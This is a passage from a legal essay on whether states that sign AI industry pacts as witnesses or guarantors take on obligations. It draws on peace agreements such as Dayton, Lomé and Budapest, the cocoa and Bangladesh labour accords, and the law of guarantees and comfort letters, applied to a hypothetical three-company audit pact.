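The best-known example is *The General Framework Agreement for Peace in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (1995), which ended the war in Bosnia. Negotiators initialed it at Dayton, Ohio, on 21 November 1995, and the leaders signed it in Paris on 14 December. Its opening words define three "Parties": Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Below their signatures, a separate block headed "Witnessed by" has lines for the European Union's special negotiator, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every undertaking in the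 agreement's eleven articles belongs to all three Parties or to two of them, and no article gives the witnesses anything to do.

The wording of the Parties' own duties also suggests that endorsement alone does not bind. In most of the articles, the Parties first "welcome and endorse" the arrangements in one of the annexes, and then promise that they "shall fully respect and promote fulfillment" of what it contains. That promise would have been unnecessary if the endorsement had already bound them. A government that only welcomes and endorses an AI commitment has not made that promise.

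Yet the witnesses did a great deal in Bosnia, and several sent troops. Their involvement stems from the annexes, which the American ambassador to the UN circulated with the main text in Albright (1995), *Letter dated 29 November 1995 from the Permanent Representative*. In the military annex, Bosnia and its two entities welcomed the "willingness of the international community" to send a force for about a year. They invited the UN Security Council to authorize the force, accepted that NATO "may" establish it, and left other states' participation to separate agreements with NATO. The annex does not oblige the United States or France to send troops. The day after the signing, the Council authorized states to take part but did not order them to.

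The list of states that sent troops also differed from the list of witnesses. Italy, Canada and Turkey contributed to the force without witnessing the agreement in Paris, while the European Union, whose negotiator was listed as a witness, had no troops to send. Any duty that a witnessing state had to keep soldiers in Bosnia came from its commitments as a NATO member or its arrangements with NATO. If the United States had decided to withdraw its troops in January 1996, the Bosnian government could have protested, but the American signature as a witness would not have given it a legal claim.

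### The moral guarantors of Lomé

No court seems to have ruled on what duties the Dayton witnesses had. The nearest ruling concerns Sierra Leone, where the government had been fighting a rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), since 1991. The two sides signed a peace agreement in Lomé, Togo, on 7 July 1999. Article 9 gave fighters on all sides an amnesty for anything they had done in pursuit of their aims. Article 34, reproduced in the PA-X Peace Agreement Database, provides that five outsiders "shall stand as Moral Guarantors" that both parties carry out the agreement with integrity and in good faith. The five were Togo, the United Nations, the Organization of African Unity, the West African regional bloc ECOWAS and the Commonwealth.

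The peace soon broke down. After RUF fighters took some 500 UN peacekeepers hostage in May 2000, President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah asked the UN to help set up a court. The UN and Sierra Leone created the Special Court for Sierra Leone by treaty in January 2002, and its statute provided that an amnesty would not bar prosecution for crimes against humanity, war crimes and other serious violations of the law of armed conflict. Two defendants, Morris Kallon and Brima Bazzy Kamara, argued that the Lomé amnesty still protected them. The court's appeals judges rejected the argument in *Prosecutor v. Kallon and Kamara* (Special Court for Sierra Leone, 2004).

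The foreign signatures mattered because the defense needed the Lomé agreement to be a treaty. If it was one, Sierra Leone and the UN could not undo the amnesty through a later treaty without the other parties' consent. Moinina Fofana, another defendant, intervened in the case, and his lawyers argued that the agreement was a treaty because six states and several international organizations had signed it along with the RUF. They said the RUF had acquired a limited legal personality as the de facto authority. The prosecution replied that the foreign states and organizations had signed as moral guarantors, to support the agreement, and that only the government and the RUF were parties.

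The judges sided with the prosecution. They found that foreign signatures do not in themselves make an agreement international, though they admitted that one could easily assume so. Almost every settlement involves a mediator or host that is not a contracting party and gains no claims or duties under the agreement. The outsiders at Lomé had stood behind the principle that both parties would act in good faith, but "the moral guarantors assumed no legal obligation". The judges also found that the RUF had no capacity to make treaties, since there was no evidence that any other state had recognized it as an entity with which it could have legal relations. Sierra Leone's parliament had ratified the agreement under a constitutional clause that covers treaties, but this did not help the defense, because international law determines whether a document is a treaty, however a state may classify it.

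That sentence about moral guarantors is the most direct judicial statement there is on the position of an AI endorser with a similar title. It is unqualified but thinly argued. Nobody was suing Togo or the UN, and the judges considered what the guarantors owed only as a step towards deciding whether the agreement was a treaty. They did not discuss the words "shall stand", which in most clauses would indicate a duty. Article 34 is not a promise because it calls the guarantors "moral" and gives them nothing to do if one side breaks the agreement.

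The ruling is more useful for AI commitments because the judges treated even foreign states that signed without a title as outsiders to the agreement. Article 34 names only one state, Togo, so the other foreign states that signed had no title under it. If the judges were right, a state does not become a party merely because it signs without a label such as "witness". Trump signed the White House Accord without such a label.

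Fox and Jones (2025), in *Peace Agreements and the Persuasive Authority of International Law*, write that the judges gave little explanation for denying the agreement treaty status. They cite the international lawyer Antonio Cassese, who argued that rebels can acquire the capacity to make international agreements if they control territory in a large and prolonged war. They add that some writers think state guarantors can make an otherwise non-binding peace agreement binding, though no view has prevailed. Olcay (2018), in *The role of international law in the negotiation of peace agreements*, agrees with the court and concludes that international law does not recognize agreements between governments and armed opposition groups as sources of international obligations.

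This dispute is about the agreement and the rebels, and its outcome would change little for the guarantors. Even if Cassese was right that the Lomé agreement could have been a treaty between Sierra Leone and the RUF, the guarantors had promised nothing specific in it. The argument that rebels can make treaties is also hard to extend to AI companies, because they do not govern territory.

### The note the UN added by hand

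When the UN signed at Lomé, the Secretary-General's representative added a handwritten statement to his signature, according to *The TRC and the Special Court for Sierra Leone*, by Sierra Leone's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. In it, the UN recorded its understanding that the amnesty would not apply to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and other serious violations of the law of armed conflict.

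Kallon's lawyers questioned the note, arguing that the Secretary-General's report showed only that he had instructed his representative to make such a statement, and that it was unclear when the representative had made it or whether in writing. In any case, they said, it could limit only what the UN did, and the government still had to honor the amnesty. The Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted that the representative had appended the statement, "presumably for avoidance of doubt".

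The UN would probably not have added the note if a moral guarantor's signature meant nothing. Most likely, it did not want to appear to approve of a pardon for war crimes, whether or not its signature created a duty. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission points out that the UN was also a moral guarantor of an earlier peace agreement, signed at Abidjan in November 1996, which contained a similar promise not to prosecute RUF members. The UN's envoy signed that agreement without any reservation, and the Commission could not find a clear reason for the change.

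The UN had morally guaranteed that the Lomé agreement would be implemented in good faith, and within three years it helped create a court that disregarded the agreement's amnesty in cases of the gravest crimes. The UN could answer the charge of bad faith by pointing to its handwritten note, although this did not satisfy the Commission. In the Commission's view, the UN and the government had both taught future combatants not to trust a peace agreement that contains an amnesty. That distrust does serious harm, much of it to future mediators, but it does not create a legal liability.

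A government that backs an AI commitment can use the same device. For example, if companies sign a pact that combines safety tests with a promise not to compete on price, a minister can state alongside the signature that the government does not support the price promise. This would make it harder for the companies to claim later that the government had approved the whole pact, though it would not change their obligations to each other.

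### Kooijmans's argument about co-signature

The Special Court had to deal with one respected writer who thought that a UN signature did have legal effects. Pieter Kooijmans, a Dutch jurist who served on the International Court of Justice, had discussed the Lusaka Protocol of 1994, an agreement between the government of Angola and the rebel movement UNITA. The Secretary-General's representative signed it as mediator, in the presence of observers from the United States, Russia and Portugal. As the judges quote it, his argument goes roughly like this:

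1. An agreement does not lose its international character merely because one side is a rebel movement.
2. The UN, an organization of states, was deeply involved in the conflict. It had deployed peacekeepers, and the Secretary-General's representative had mediated throughout.
3. That representative co-signed the settlement.
4. A rebel movement that signs together with the UN in these circumstances makes its promises to the UN as well as to the government.
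5. UNITA was therefore bound to the UN as well as to the government.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which Kooijmans supports with little more than the phrase "must be assumed". He could, however, cite later events. When UNITA failed to carry out the protocol, the Security Council referred to UNITA's "obligations" under it, demanded that UNITA comply, and imposed a travel ban on its senior officials in 1997.

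The Special Court for Sierra Leone disagreed on two grounds. First, mediation and the presence of peacekeepers, who generally come with the consent of the state concerned, could not "add up to a source of obligation" to perform an agreement to which the UN was not a party. Second, the Council had imposed the sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it respond to threats to international peace. It did so because the situation was dangerous, not to enforce a contract.

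The second reply is convincing, since the Council could have imposed the same ban on UNITA without the protocol. The first is weaker because Kooijmans relied on the co-signature, and the judges left it out of the list of facts that they found insufficient. They also assumed that the UN was not a party, which a defender of his argument would say was the very question at issue. A better reply is that the protocol shows the representative signed as mediator. The capacity in which people sign ought to limit what others can read into their signatures, and someone who wants to be owed a promise can ask for a clause that says so.

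Even if Kooijmans was right that UNITA owed something to the UN, it does not follow that the UN owed anything to UNITA, the Angolan government or anyone else. Applied to the three-company pact, his argument would mean that C promised the endorser, State W, as well as A and B, to wait for the audit. When C broke the pact, W would have its own grievance against C, and perhaps a claim under national law, but A and B would have no new claim against W. The argument might therefore appeal to a government that wants to hold companies to their pledges, but it does not help anyone hold the government to account.

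### What a clause can do that a label cannot

The most systematic treatment of these titles is Varga's *Witnesses and Guarantors* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on peace settlements. Varga finds that calling someone a witness or guarantor has few consequences in itself. Stewart's review of the volume, *Lex Pacificatoria, Jus Post Bellum, or Just "Good Practice"?* (2023), quotes a passage that makes the same point about "the mere signature of international actors" where the agreement expresses no obligations for them. An outsider can acquire rights and duties under a peace agreement only through particular provisions, which Varga explains by analogy with the Vienna Convention's rules on third states.

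The Special Court classified the whole Lomé agreement as domestic. But in Varga's view, one provision can fall under international law because it gives rights or duties to an outside state, while the rest remains domestic. The whole agreement becomes international only if that provision cannot be separated from the rest.

The analogy from peace agreements to company pacts needs some caution. Suppose the three-company pact contained a clause under which State W "shall give State G the auditors' reports within ten days". If the two foreign ministers signed the pact with that clause in it, W and G may well have made a small treaty inside a private contract. The clause is easy to separate from the rest of the pact, so the companies' promises would stay under national law. If W had instead promised the companies a secure building for the auditors, that promise would more naturally be read as an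 ordinary contract with a government. In either case, the words "witnessed by" would not release W from its promise, and the promise would not make W answerable for C's training run.

States that want to take on duties in someone else's conflict usually know how to do it. Nash (2019), in *Interstate Agreements to End Intrastate Conflicts*, counts 206 agreements between 1990 and 2016 in which states made commitments to one another about a conflict inside a state, and 1,249 signed by the internal parties to such conflicts. In 2003, for example, Britain and Ireland agreed to set up an independent body to monitor whether paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland were ending their activity. Britain was to appoint two of its four members, and Ireland and the United States one each. Two governments that wanted an independent body to monitor AI companies could copy this agreement almost word for word.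 Compared with such an agreement, signing as a witness looks like a deliberate choice to promise less.

### The cocoa protocol and its nine witnesses

Companies have also signed safety and labor pacts with officials as witnesses, and these pacts are closer to AI commitments than a peace agreement is. In 2001, American newspapers reported that children were working as slaves on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. Representative Eliot Engel persuaded the House of Representatives to vote for $250,000 to develop a label for chocolate made without slave labor. According to *Ending the Worst Forms of Child Labor and Forced Labor* (Harkin, 2002), a speech to the US Senate, Senator Tom Harkin then told the chocolate companies that they could avoid legislation in the Senate only by committing to a plan with deadlines and bringing in unions, campaigners and other interested groups. The result was the Harkin-Engel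 Protocol of 19 September 2001, under which the industry was to have a system of public certification in place by July 2005.

The protocol has three groups of signatures. In the first, the heads of two industry bodies, the Chocolate Manufacturers Association and the World Cocoa Foundation, "commit" their organizations and all their members to work with others to fulfill it. In the second, nine people "hereby witness the commitment" of the industry's leaders. They were Harkin, Engel, Senator Herbert Kohl, Ivory Coast's ambassador, an official of the International Labour Organization (ILO, the UN agency for labor standards), a union leader and three campaigners. In the third, eight company heads, including those of Nestlé's American chocolate business, Hershey and Mars, "personally support" the protocol, which is the weakest wording of the three and leaves the commitment to their trade associations.

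The witness clause is of the longer kind and covers a commitment "evidenced on September 19, 2001 and henceforth". "Henceforth" describes the industry's commitment, so it does not make the witnesses responsible for the years that followed. They observed that the industry had committed itself for the future, but did not promise that it would deliver. The three legislators could not have bound the United States even with stronger language, because individual members of Congress have no authority to make promises on its behalf.

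Two months later, the ILO witnessed a related joint statement by industry groups, unions and campaigners. The drafters took care not to make the ILO a party by accident. Its official's name appears at the end with everyone else's, but the text lists the "Signatories" by name and the ILO is not among them.

The protocol creates no tribunal, penalty or complaints procedure. It calls for a "binding" memorandum of cooperation by May 2002, which suggests that the drafters did not consider the protocol itself binding. The industry missed the 2005 deadline. On the tenth anniversary, three campaign groups complained in a statement carried by FoodBev that the companies had obtained a voluntary agreement in place of a law, and that hundreds of thousands of children were still doing the worst kinds of work on West African cocoa farms. The groups had no legal claim against the nine witnesses under the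 protocol, and it is hard to see what claim they could have had.

The legislators' main contribution was the threat of a law, which they could make without signing anything. When they later wanted a role in carrying out the protocol, they joined a new document, the *Declaration of Joint Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol*. It lists Harkin and Engel as "Participants" together with the US Department of Labor, the governments of Ivory Coast and Ghana, and the industry. Any commitments each of them took on come from that declaration, not from the witness block of 2001.

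### The Bangladesh accord and its arbitrations

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,000 people, many of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year program of factory inspections and repairs. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, and the number of brands reached 220 by July 2015.

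The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* allowed campaign groups that had signed an earlier memorandum to become "signed witnesses". The Clean Clothes Campaign recounts that it and several others had spent 2011 negotiating that memorandum with companies such as Gap, which in the end refused to sign. The Accord records the witnesses' intention to support the program but does not require them to inspect factories or help pay for it. They have no seats on the steering committee, where the unions and the companies each have up to three and a representative of the ILO serves as neutral chair.

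Unlike the cocoa protocol, this pact is legally enforceable. A dispute "between the parties" goes first to the steering committee, which has 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side can then appeal to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the courts of the country where the losing signatory is based. Unions and brands could therefore bring claims against each other. The witnesses could not sensibly count as parties for this purpose. The pact commits its "signatories" to finance the program, so if signing as a witness made someone a signatory in that sense, the campaigners would have had to help pay for it.

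The two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the clause against two brands in 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) records that the unions accused each brand of failing to make its suppliers carry out repairs by the mandatory deadlines and to negotiate prices that would let the suppliers afford the work. They asked for an order that the brands put the cost of repairs into escrow (an account held by a neutral party) and give workers hazard pay. The steering committee could not agree on the merits. In one case, the minutes record a split of three union representatives against three from the brands. The ILO chair did not break the tie and noted that the unions could now take the charge further.

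The brands objected that a deadlock was not a decision, so there was nothing to appeal. The arbitrators disagreed in September 2017 and allowed both cases to go ahead. The brands also wanted blanket confidentiality. The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret but refused to close the proceedings entirely. To explain why the public had a genuine interest in the cases, they mentioned the campaign groups' role as witnesses and advisers, along with the involvement of the ILO and the government of Bangladesh. A witness signature can thus have a small effect on how a tribunal treats a dispute without giving the witness a duty or a claim.

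The arbitrators did not rule on whether the brands had broken the pact. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that both brands settled before a hearing planned for March 2018, and that the arbitrators closed the cases that July. One brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into the unions' fund for workers in global supply chains, according to IndustriALL. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) adds that both brands met their terms in full. The unions did not claim anything from the campaign groups or the ILO.

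The accord's clause on the steering committee gave the ILO the job of chairing it, and an AI pact might well give an international body a similar job. But brands and unions cannot oblige an international organization to take such a job by writing it into their contract. If the ILO owed them anything, it was because it had agreed to take the post, and its duty would have been to run the committee fairly. Taking the post did not make it answerable for a brand's unrepaired factory.

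The cocoa protocol had more prominent witnesses, including three members of Congress and an ambassador, than the Bangladesh accord, whose witnesses were campaigners. But the accord led to payments because it specified who owed what and gave the other side a forum for complaints.

### State W after the breach

C has now trained its model without an audit, and A and B turn to State W, whose minister attested that the three companies signed the pact. That attestation is still true, because they did sign. W promised nothing about C's later conduct. The other governments that delayed their own rules are in no better position than A and B if they have only W's signature as a witness.

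W also did not make a treaty with State G by signing on the same page. *Anglo-Iranian Oil* already made that unlikely, and G could see from the words "witnessed by" that W was not promising it anything. G's own signature is harder to dismiss as non-binding, because its minister signed as "guarantor" without "moral". The Special Court's remark about Lomé does not settle what "guarantor" means on its own.

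W could still face legal claims on different facts. If C's chief executive had never signed, and W's minister had attested a signature he knew to be false, A and B might have a claim for having relied on it, subject to the immunities that protect foreign states in national courts. If the minister had told reporters at the ceremony that his government would ensure that all three companies complied, a case against W should rest on that statement rather than on his signature as witness.

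## Guaranteeing that others will perform

Governments use the word "guarantor" loosely, whereas banks and parent companies give it a fairly exact meaning. State G signed the three-company pact as guarantor, so what it owes depends a good deal on which meaning applies.

### The parts of a guarantee

In private law, a complete guarantee identifies the duty it backs, called the principal duty, such as a borrower's duty to repay a loan. It also specifies what triggers the guarantee, what the guarantor must then do, who can demand it, and the most the guarantor can owe. By signing under the companies' promises, G's minister arguably identified the principal duty, but none of the other terms.

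Guarantors' duties vary. The law firm CMS distinguishes a promise to pay the instalments that a borrower misses from a "see to it" promise that the borrower will perform the agreement. In *Lep Air Services v Rolloswin Investments Ltd; Moschi v LEP Air Services* (1973), the House of Lords treated a guarantor's duty as the "see to it" kind. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) gives the example of a company that guaranteed a train supplier's performance to the buyer. If the engines and gearboxes did not work, the supplier would breach its own contract, which would put the guarantor in breach as well. The guarantor would owe damages for the buyer's loss even if it had urged the supplier to do better.

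A guarantor generally owes no more than the debtor, which English lawyers call the principle of co-extensiveness. If a contract caps the debtor's liability at £1 million, the cap normally applies to the guarantor too, although the parties can agree otherwise.

An *indemnity* is a promise to make good a loss whether or not anyone else has broken a duty. A large sum depended on the difference in *NatWest Market NV & Anor v CMIS Nederland BV & Anor*, which the High Court in London decided in 2025. The CMIS companies had signed deeds promising to cover sums that certain mortgage-holding companies owed NatWest but could not pay. NatWest claimed about €155 million, according to Taylor Wessing's *Guarantee or indemnity* (2025). CMIS answered that the deeds were guarantees. The mortgage-holding companies were allowed to put off paying until they had the money, so CMIS argued that nothing was due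 from it either.

The judge disagreed and held that CMIS had taken on a payment duty of its own. The deeds never used the words "guarantee" or "guarantor", and the lawyers who drafted them knew the difference. But the judge accepted that a label is only an indication, and that courts must look at the substance of the promise.

### The comfort letter in Kleinwort Benson

A parent company that wants to reassure its subsidiary's bank without giving a guarantee often writes a *comfort letter*, which expresses support in terms that may or may not bind the parent. Companies often do this because a guarantee would have to appear in their accounts. Public endorsements of AI commitments are more like comfort letters than guarantees.

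The leading English case began in 1983, when Malaysia Mining Corporation set up a subsidiary with only £1.5 million in capital to trade in London. Wittuhn (1990) recounts in *Kleinwort Benson Limited v. Malaysian Mining Corporation Berhad* that the subsidiary needed to borrow far more, and that the bank Kleinwort Benson proposed that the parent guarantee the loan. The parent replied that it did not guarantee its subsidiaries' debts but would write a comfort letter. The bank agreed and charged a higher rate. It lent up to £5 million at first and later up to £10 million.

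The letter had three operative paragraphs. In the first, the parent confirmed that it knew and approved of the loan. In the second, it confirmed that "we will not reduce" its financial interest in the subsidiary until the bank had been repaid or had accepted new shareholders. In the third, it wrote "It is our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary could at all times meet its liabilities to the bank.

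The subsidiary failed when the tin market collapsed in 1985, and the parent refused to pay. At first instance, the judge, Hirst, held that the third paragraph was a contractual promise and awarded the bank about £12.3 million including interest. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 1989 in *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation*. Ralph Gibson, giving the main judgment, read the third paragraph as a statement of fact about the parent's policy on the day it wrote the letter. The statement was true, and it did not become false when the policy changed. The letter's wording supported this reading, since the parent had written "we will not" about its shareholding and could have written "we will" about the debts. The negotiations also supported it, since both sides knew that the parent had refused to give a guarantee. Ralph Gibson concluded that the parent had assumed "a moral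 responsibility only".

Other courts might have decided differently. In December 1989 an Australian judge, Andrew Rogers, considered a letter in which a shareholder confirmed that it was "our practice to ensure" that an affiliate could pay its debts. He ruled that this bound the shareholder, and objected to leaving business promises in a "twilight zone of merely honourable engagement". He also complained that the English judges had read a commercial letter too closely. Ellinger (1991), in *Reflections on Letters of Comfort*, is not persuaded by that complaint, because both sides' lawyers had gone through many drafts of the Australian letter. Ellinger prefers the German approach. German lawyers distinguish "soft" letters, which express awareness and goodwill and do not bind, from "hard" ones, which commit the writer to something, such as keeping the subsidiary able to pay. Ellinger thinks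 a German court would probably have treated the Kleinwort Benson letter as hard and enforced even its third paragraph.

A minister who says "it is our policy to ensure that frontier models are audited" is using the same form of words as that paragraph. On the English reasoning, the government is committed only to the statement being true when the minister makes it. The Australian and German views are less favourable to the minister, but both grew out of loans in which a bank had bargained for the wording and lent money because of it, and few companies bargain for a line in a minister's speech.

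### Belgium and Luxembourg

Between governments, a "guarantee" can mean more than a promise to answer for a debt. *Window for Peace* (Dwyer 2017) uses the term for peace operations that monitor, support or enforce the riskiest security provisions of a ceasefire or peace agreement, such as disarmament. In 1996, for instance, the United Nations promised to monitor the ceasefire in Guatemala and verify that the rebels demobilized. A guarantor in this sense must carry out these tasks, but it does not owe compensation merely because an armed group fails to disarm.

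The older treaties of guarantee look more like the private-law kind, but they often omit the same parts that State G left out. Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and in 1839 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia recognized it by treaty as an independent and perpetually neutral state. They placed the articles of the settlement "under the guarantee of" their sovereigns. The text did not specify what a guarantor had to do if Belgium was invaded, or whether each of the five had to act if the others would not.

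Luxembourg became neutral in 1867, after a French attempt to buy it from the Dutch king had nearly led to war with Prussia. The European powers put its neutrality under their "collective guarantee". Within weeks the British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, told the House of Commons that "collective" meant the guarantors could be called on to act together, but none of them had to act alone. He compared the arrangement to limited liability, since Britain would not have to make up for the others if they declined to join in. The prime minister, Lord Derby, gave the same reading in the House of Lords.

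France and Prussia, the states most likely to invade Luxembourg, were among the guarantors. Under this reading, either could release the other guarantors by invading, since it would hardly join collective action against itself. Critics at the time said that this made the guarantee worthless. A less drastic reading of "collective" requires the guarantors to seek common action first but still binds the rest if one defects. But Stanley had helped to negotiate the treaty, and a state relying on a guarantee cannot safely assume that the guarantor will choose the more generous reading.

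Germany invaded Luxembourg on 2 August 1914 and Belgium two days later. When the French ambassador asked about Luxembourg, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, referred him to the doctrine of 1867. Britain went to war after the invasion of Belgium. One adjective doesn't fully explain the different responses. The British cabinet had agreed only days earlier that Belgium would be a question of policy rather than of legal obligation, and Belgium's coast mattered far more to Britain than Luxembourg did.

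Commercial lawyers solve this problem with the phrase "jointly and severally", which lets a creditor demand the whole sum from any one guarantor. If five governments together guaranteed $500 million under an AI pact without such a phrase, each could argue that it owed at most $100 million or, following Stanley, nothing until the other four had paid.

### The right to take action in Cyprus

Britain, Greece, Turkey and the new Republic of Cyprus signed a treaty in August 1960 in which Cyprus undertook to stay independent and not to unite with any other state, and the other three guaranteed its independence, its territory and the basic articles of its constitution. Article IV sets out how the guarantors may respond to a breach. In the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty of Guarantee* (2024), the three guarantors "undertake to consult together" about what is needed to have the treaty observed.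 If they cannot act in concert, each of them "reserves the right to take action", but "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs created by" the treaty. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty Concerning The Establishment of The Republic of Cyprus* has practically the same words, so the dispute has always been about what they mean.

On 15 July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey's prime minister flew to London to propose joint action, Britain declined, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Turkey relied on Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee. It argued that "action" by a single guarantor had to include force, because the article already provides for "representations or measures" by all three, and there would have been no point in reserving a right only to protest.

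Cyprus and Greece answered that "action" meant peaceful action. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state, with narrow exceptions, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over any conflicting treaty. On this view, the guarantors could not have reserved a right to invade. Turkey's supporters reply that Cyprus had consented in advance, but that consent would have covered only the "sole aim" of restoring the arrangements of 1960. The coup leaders fell within days, yet Turkish forces advanced again in August and took and kept more than a third of the island. That second advance is very hard to justify under Article IV, even if the first landing was lawful.

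No court has settled what "action" means in Article IV, but nobody disputes that the guarantors' only duty after a breach was to consult, and that anything beyond that was a right. In 1976 a House of Commons select committee concluded that Britain had had a legal right and a moral obligation to intervene, but it did not find that Britain had broken a legal duty by staying out. This distinction between duties and rights is more useful to endorsers of AI commitments than the meaning of "action". A state could likewise "guarantee" an AI pact in terms that let it inspect or sanction a company that cheats, without owing anything to the companies that comply.

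### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union and agreed to give it up. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The full text, in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), has six short paragraphs. The three nuclear powers reaffirm that they will respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and not use nuclear weapons against it except in defined circumstances. They will seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffers, or is threatened with, aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". All four countries will consult if a question arises about these commitments.

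The English title of the Budapest Memorandum uses the word "assurances". The equally authentic Russian and Ukrainian versions use the ordinary words for "guarantees", as does the UN's French translation, which the parties did not write. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, argues that the difference was deliberate. Ukraine's parliament would accept only a legally binding guarantee, and the United States and Russia would not give one, so the negotiators wrote a text that each side could describe in its own way. Russian and Ukrainian both have closer equivalents of "assurances" that the drafters could have used. In the Ukrainian version, the memorandum also "enters into force" on signature, as treaties do, whereas in the English version it only "will become applicable".

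The four states still disagree about the memorandum's legal status. Ukraine registered it with the UN as a treaty in 2014, and Soldatenko considers the lack of objections from Britain and the United States evidence that it is one. Russia has called it a political declaration. The United States publicly maintains that the memorandum is not legally binding, according to the encyclopedia article *Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances*, although Antony Blinken, as secretary of state, avoided a direct answer when a reporter asked about legal obligations.

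Even if Ukraine is right that the memorandum is a treaty and that it gives "guarantees", Britain and the United States did not promise in it to defend Ukraine or arm it against a conventional attack. Russia would have broken the treaty, as it has broken the UN Charter, but no paragraph makes one signatory responsible for another's breach. Five of the six paragraphs cover each signatory's own conduct or joint consultation. The other requires them to approach the Security Council, but only after a nuclear attack or threat. Two of the negotiators, Borys Tarasyuk of Ukraine and Steven Pifer of the United States, recalled that the American side also promised orally to take a strong interest and respond if Russia violated the deal. That promise would come closer to a guarantee, but nobody has published who made it or what response it covered.

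The duty to consult has had some value. A former senior Ukrainian diplomat, Oleksandr Chalyi, credited it with helping to resolve a dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island in 2003. But in March 2014, after Russian troops had occupied Crimea, Russia's foreign minister did not attend the consultations that the other three held in Paris.

### The Gaza declaration of October 2025

A more recent document shows how readily states are called guarantors without having defined the term. On 13 October 2025, three days after a ceasefire in Gaza took effect, the presidents of the United States, Egypt and Turkey and the emir of Qatar signed a declaration at Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. Representatives of 26 other countries attended, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, and Israel's prime minister declined to attend. Gulf Times' *US, Qatar, Egypt, Turkey sign Gaza declaration* reported that the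 four had signed "as the guarantors" of the deal, and quoted Trump's prediction that the document would spell out "rules and regulations and lots of other things".

The signatories of *The Trump Declaration for Enduring Peace and Prosperity* (2025), which the White House filed among its presidential memoranda, did not guarantee that Israel and Hamas would keep the ceasefire. They "support and stand behind" Trump's efforts to end the war and commit themselves to settling future disputes by diplomacy (Ynetnews, *At Mideast summit, Trump and regional leaders pledge to resolve conflicts*). Their strongest phrase, "Together, we will implement this agreement", is a promise about their own conduct, and one could argue that it makes them undertaking parties of a sort. But the declaration does not divide the work between them or require any specific step from any of them if Israel or Hamas breaks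 the ceasefire, and neither Israel nor Hamas signed it.

*The Sharm el-Sheikh Agreement and the Future of the Middle East*, published by the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, treats the underlying plan as a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, and adds that a Security Council resolution could make it binding. Just Security's *Follow the Law, Not the Plan* (2026) recounts that the Council endorsed the plan a month later in Resolution 2803. Any duties under that resolution come from the Council's powers, not from the four signatures.

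### Whether one can guarantee a promise that does not bind

All of this assumes that C owed a legal duty that G could guarantee. Many AI commitments are expressly voluntary, and if the three-company pact is one of them, C owed A and B nothing in law when it trained its model. G could then argue that it is not liable, because a guarantor promises that the debtor will do what it owes, and a debtor that owes nothing cannot default. Lord Selborne said in 1874 that "until there is a principal debtor there can be no suretyship". Singapore Law Watch's *The Law of Guarantees* states the modern rule similarly: when the debtor's contract is void, the guarantor is not liable, but someone who gave an indemnity still is.

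That last distinction allows a reply, as *Yeoman Credit Ltd. v. Latter* (1961) shows. A finance company supplied a car on hire purchase to a buyer whom everyone knew to be under 21. He paid the deposit but no instalments, and the company took the car back and sold it at a loss. His contract was void under an 1874 act that protected minors, so the company claimed £182 8s from Clifford Owen, an adult who had signed a form headed "indemnity and undertaking". Owen argued that the form was a guarantee, and that a guarantee of a void contract is void. The county court agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Owen had promised to cover any loss on the deal and not merely the buyer's defaults. One of the judges thought that when everyone knows the first promise is unenforceable, a court should lean towards reading the backer's promise as an indemnity, since otherwise the lender would have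 asked for a worthless document. Parliament removed the problem for minors' contracts in 1987, but not for unenforceable promises in general.

Indian judges reached a similar result in an older case, *Kashiba v. Shripat* (1894), using an example retold in a judgment on Indian Kanoon. Someone asks a friend to lend a crying child a guinea to play with, and promises to replace the coin if the child loses it. If the child does lose it, the person who made the promise owes the friend a guinea even though the child owes nothing, and even if the promise is called a guarantee.

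So a backer can certainly make an independent promise about an event that breaches no duty. It is harder to tell whether an ambiguous backer has done so, and here the analogy with minors seems weaker than it first looks. The car buyer's contract failed because the law protected him, even though the adults involved meant it to bind, whereas a voluntary AI pact does not bind because the parties chose that. If three companies choose not to be bound, the natural inference is that the government signing beside them did not mean to be bound either. A guarantor that pays can also normally take over the creditor's claim against the debtor, but G would have no claim to take over if C had broken no duty, and governments do not usually accept such a bargain by implication.

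International law has no strict rule that a guarantee fails if the duty it backs fails, and states have often guaranteed situations rather than the performance of another party's duty. The powers guaranteed the "principle" of Luxembourg's neutrality, and the Cyprus guarantors protected a "state of affairs". G could promise State W, in a treaty, to act if any company trained a certain kind of model without an audit, even if the company had never promised anyone anything, but G would have to state that commitment explicitly.

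### State G under three wordings

Suppose that A and B waited for their audits and can prove that waiting cost A $420 million and B $280 million. Suppose also that G wrote something more informative than "guarantor" beside its signature, that ordinary English-style contract law applies, and that G's minister had authority under G's law to commit public money.

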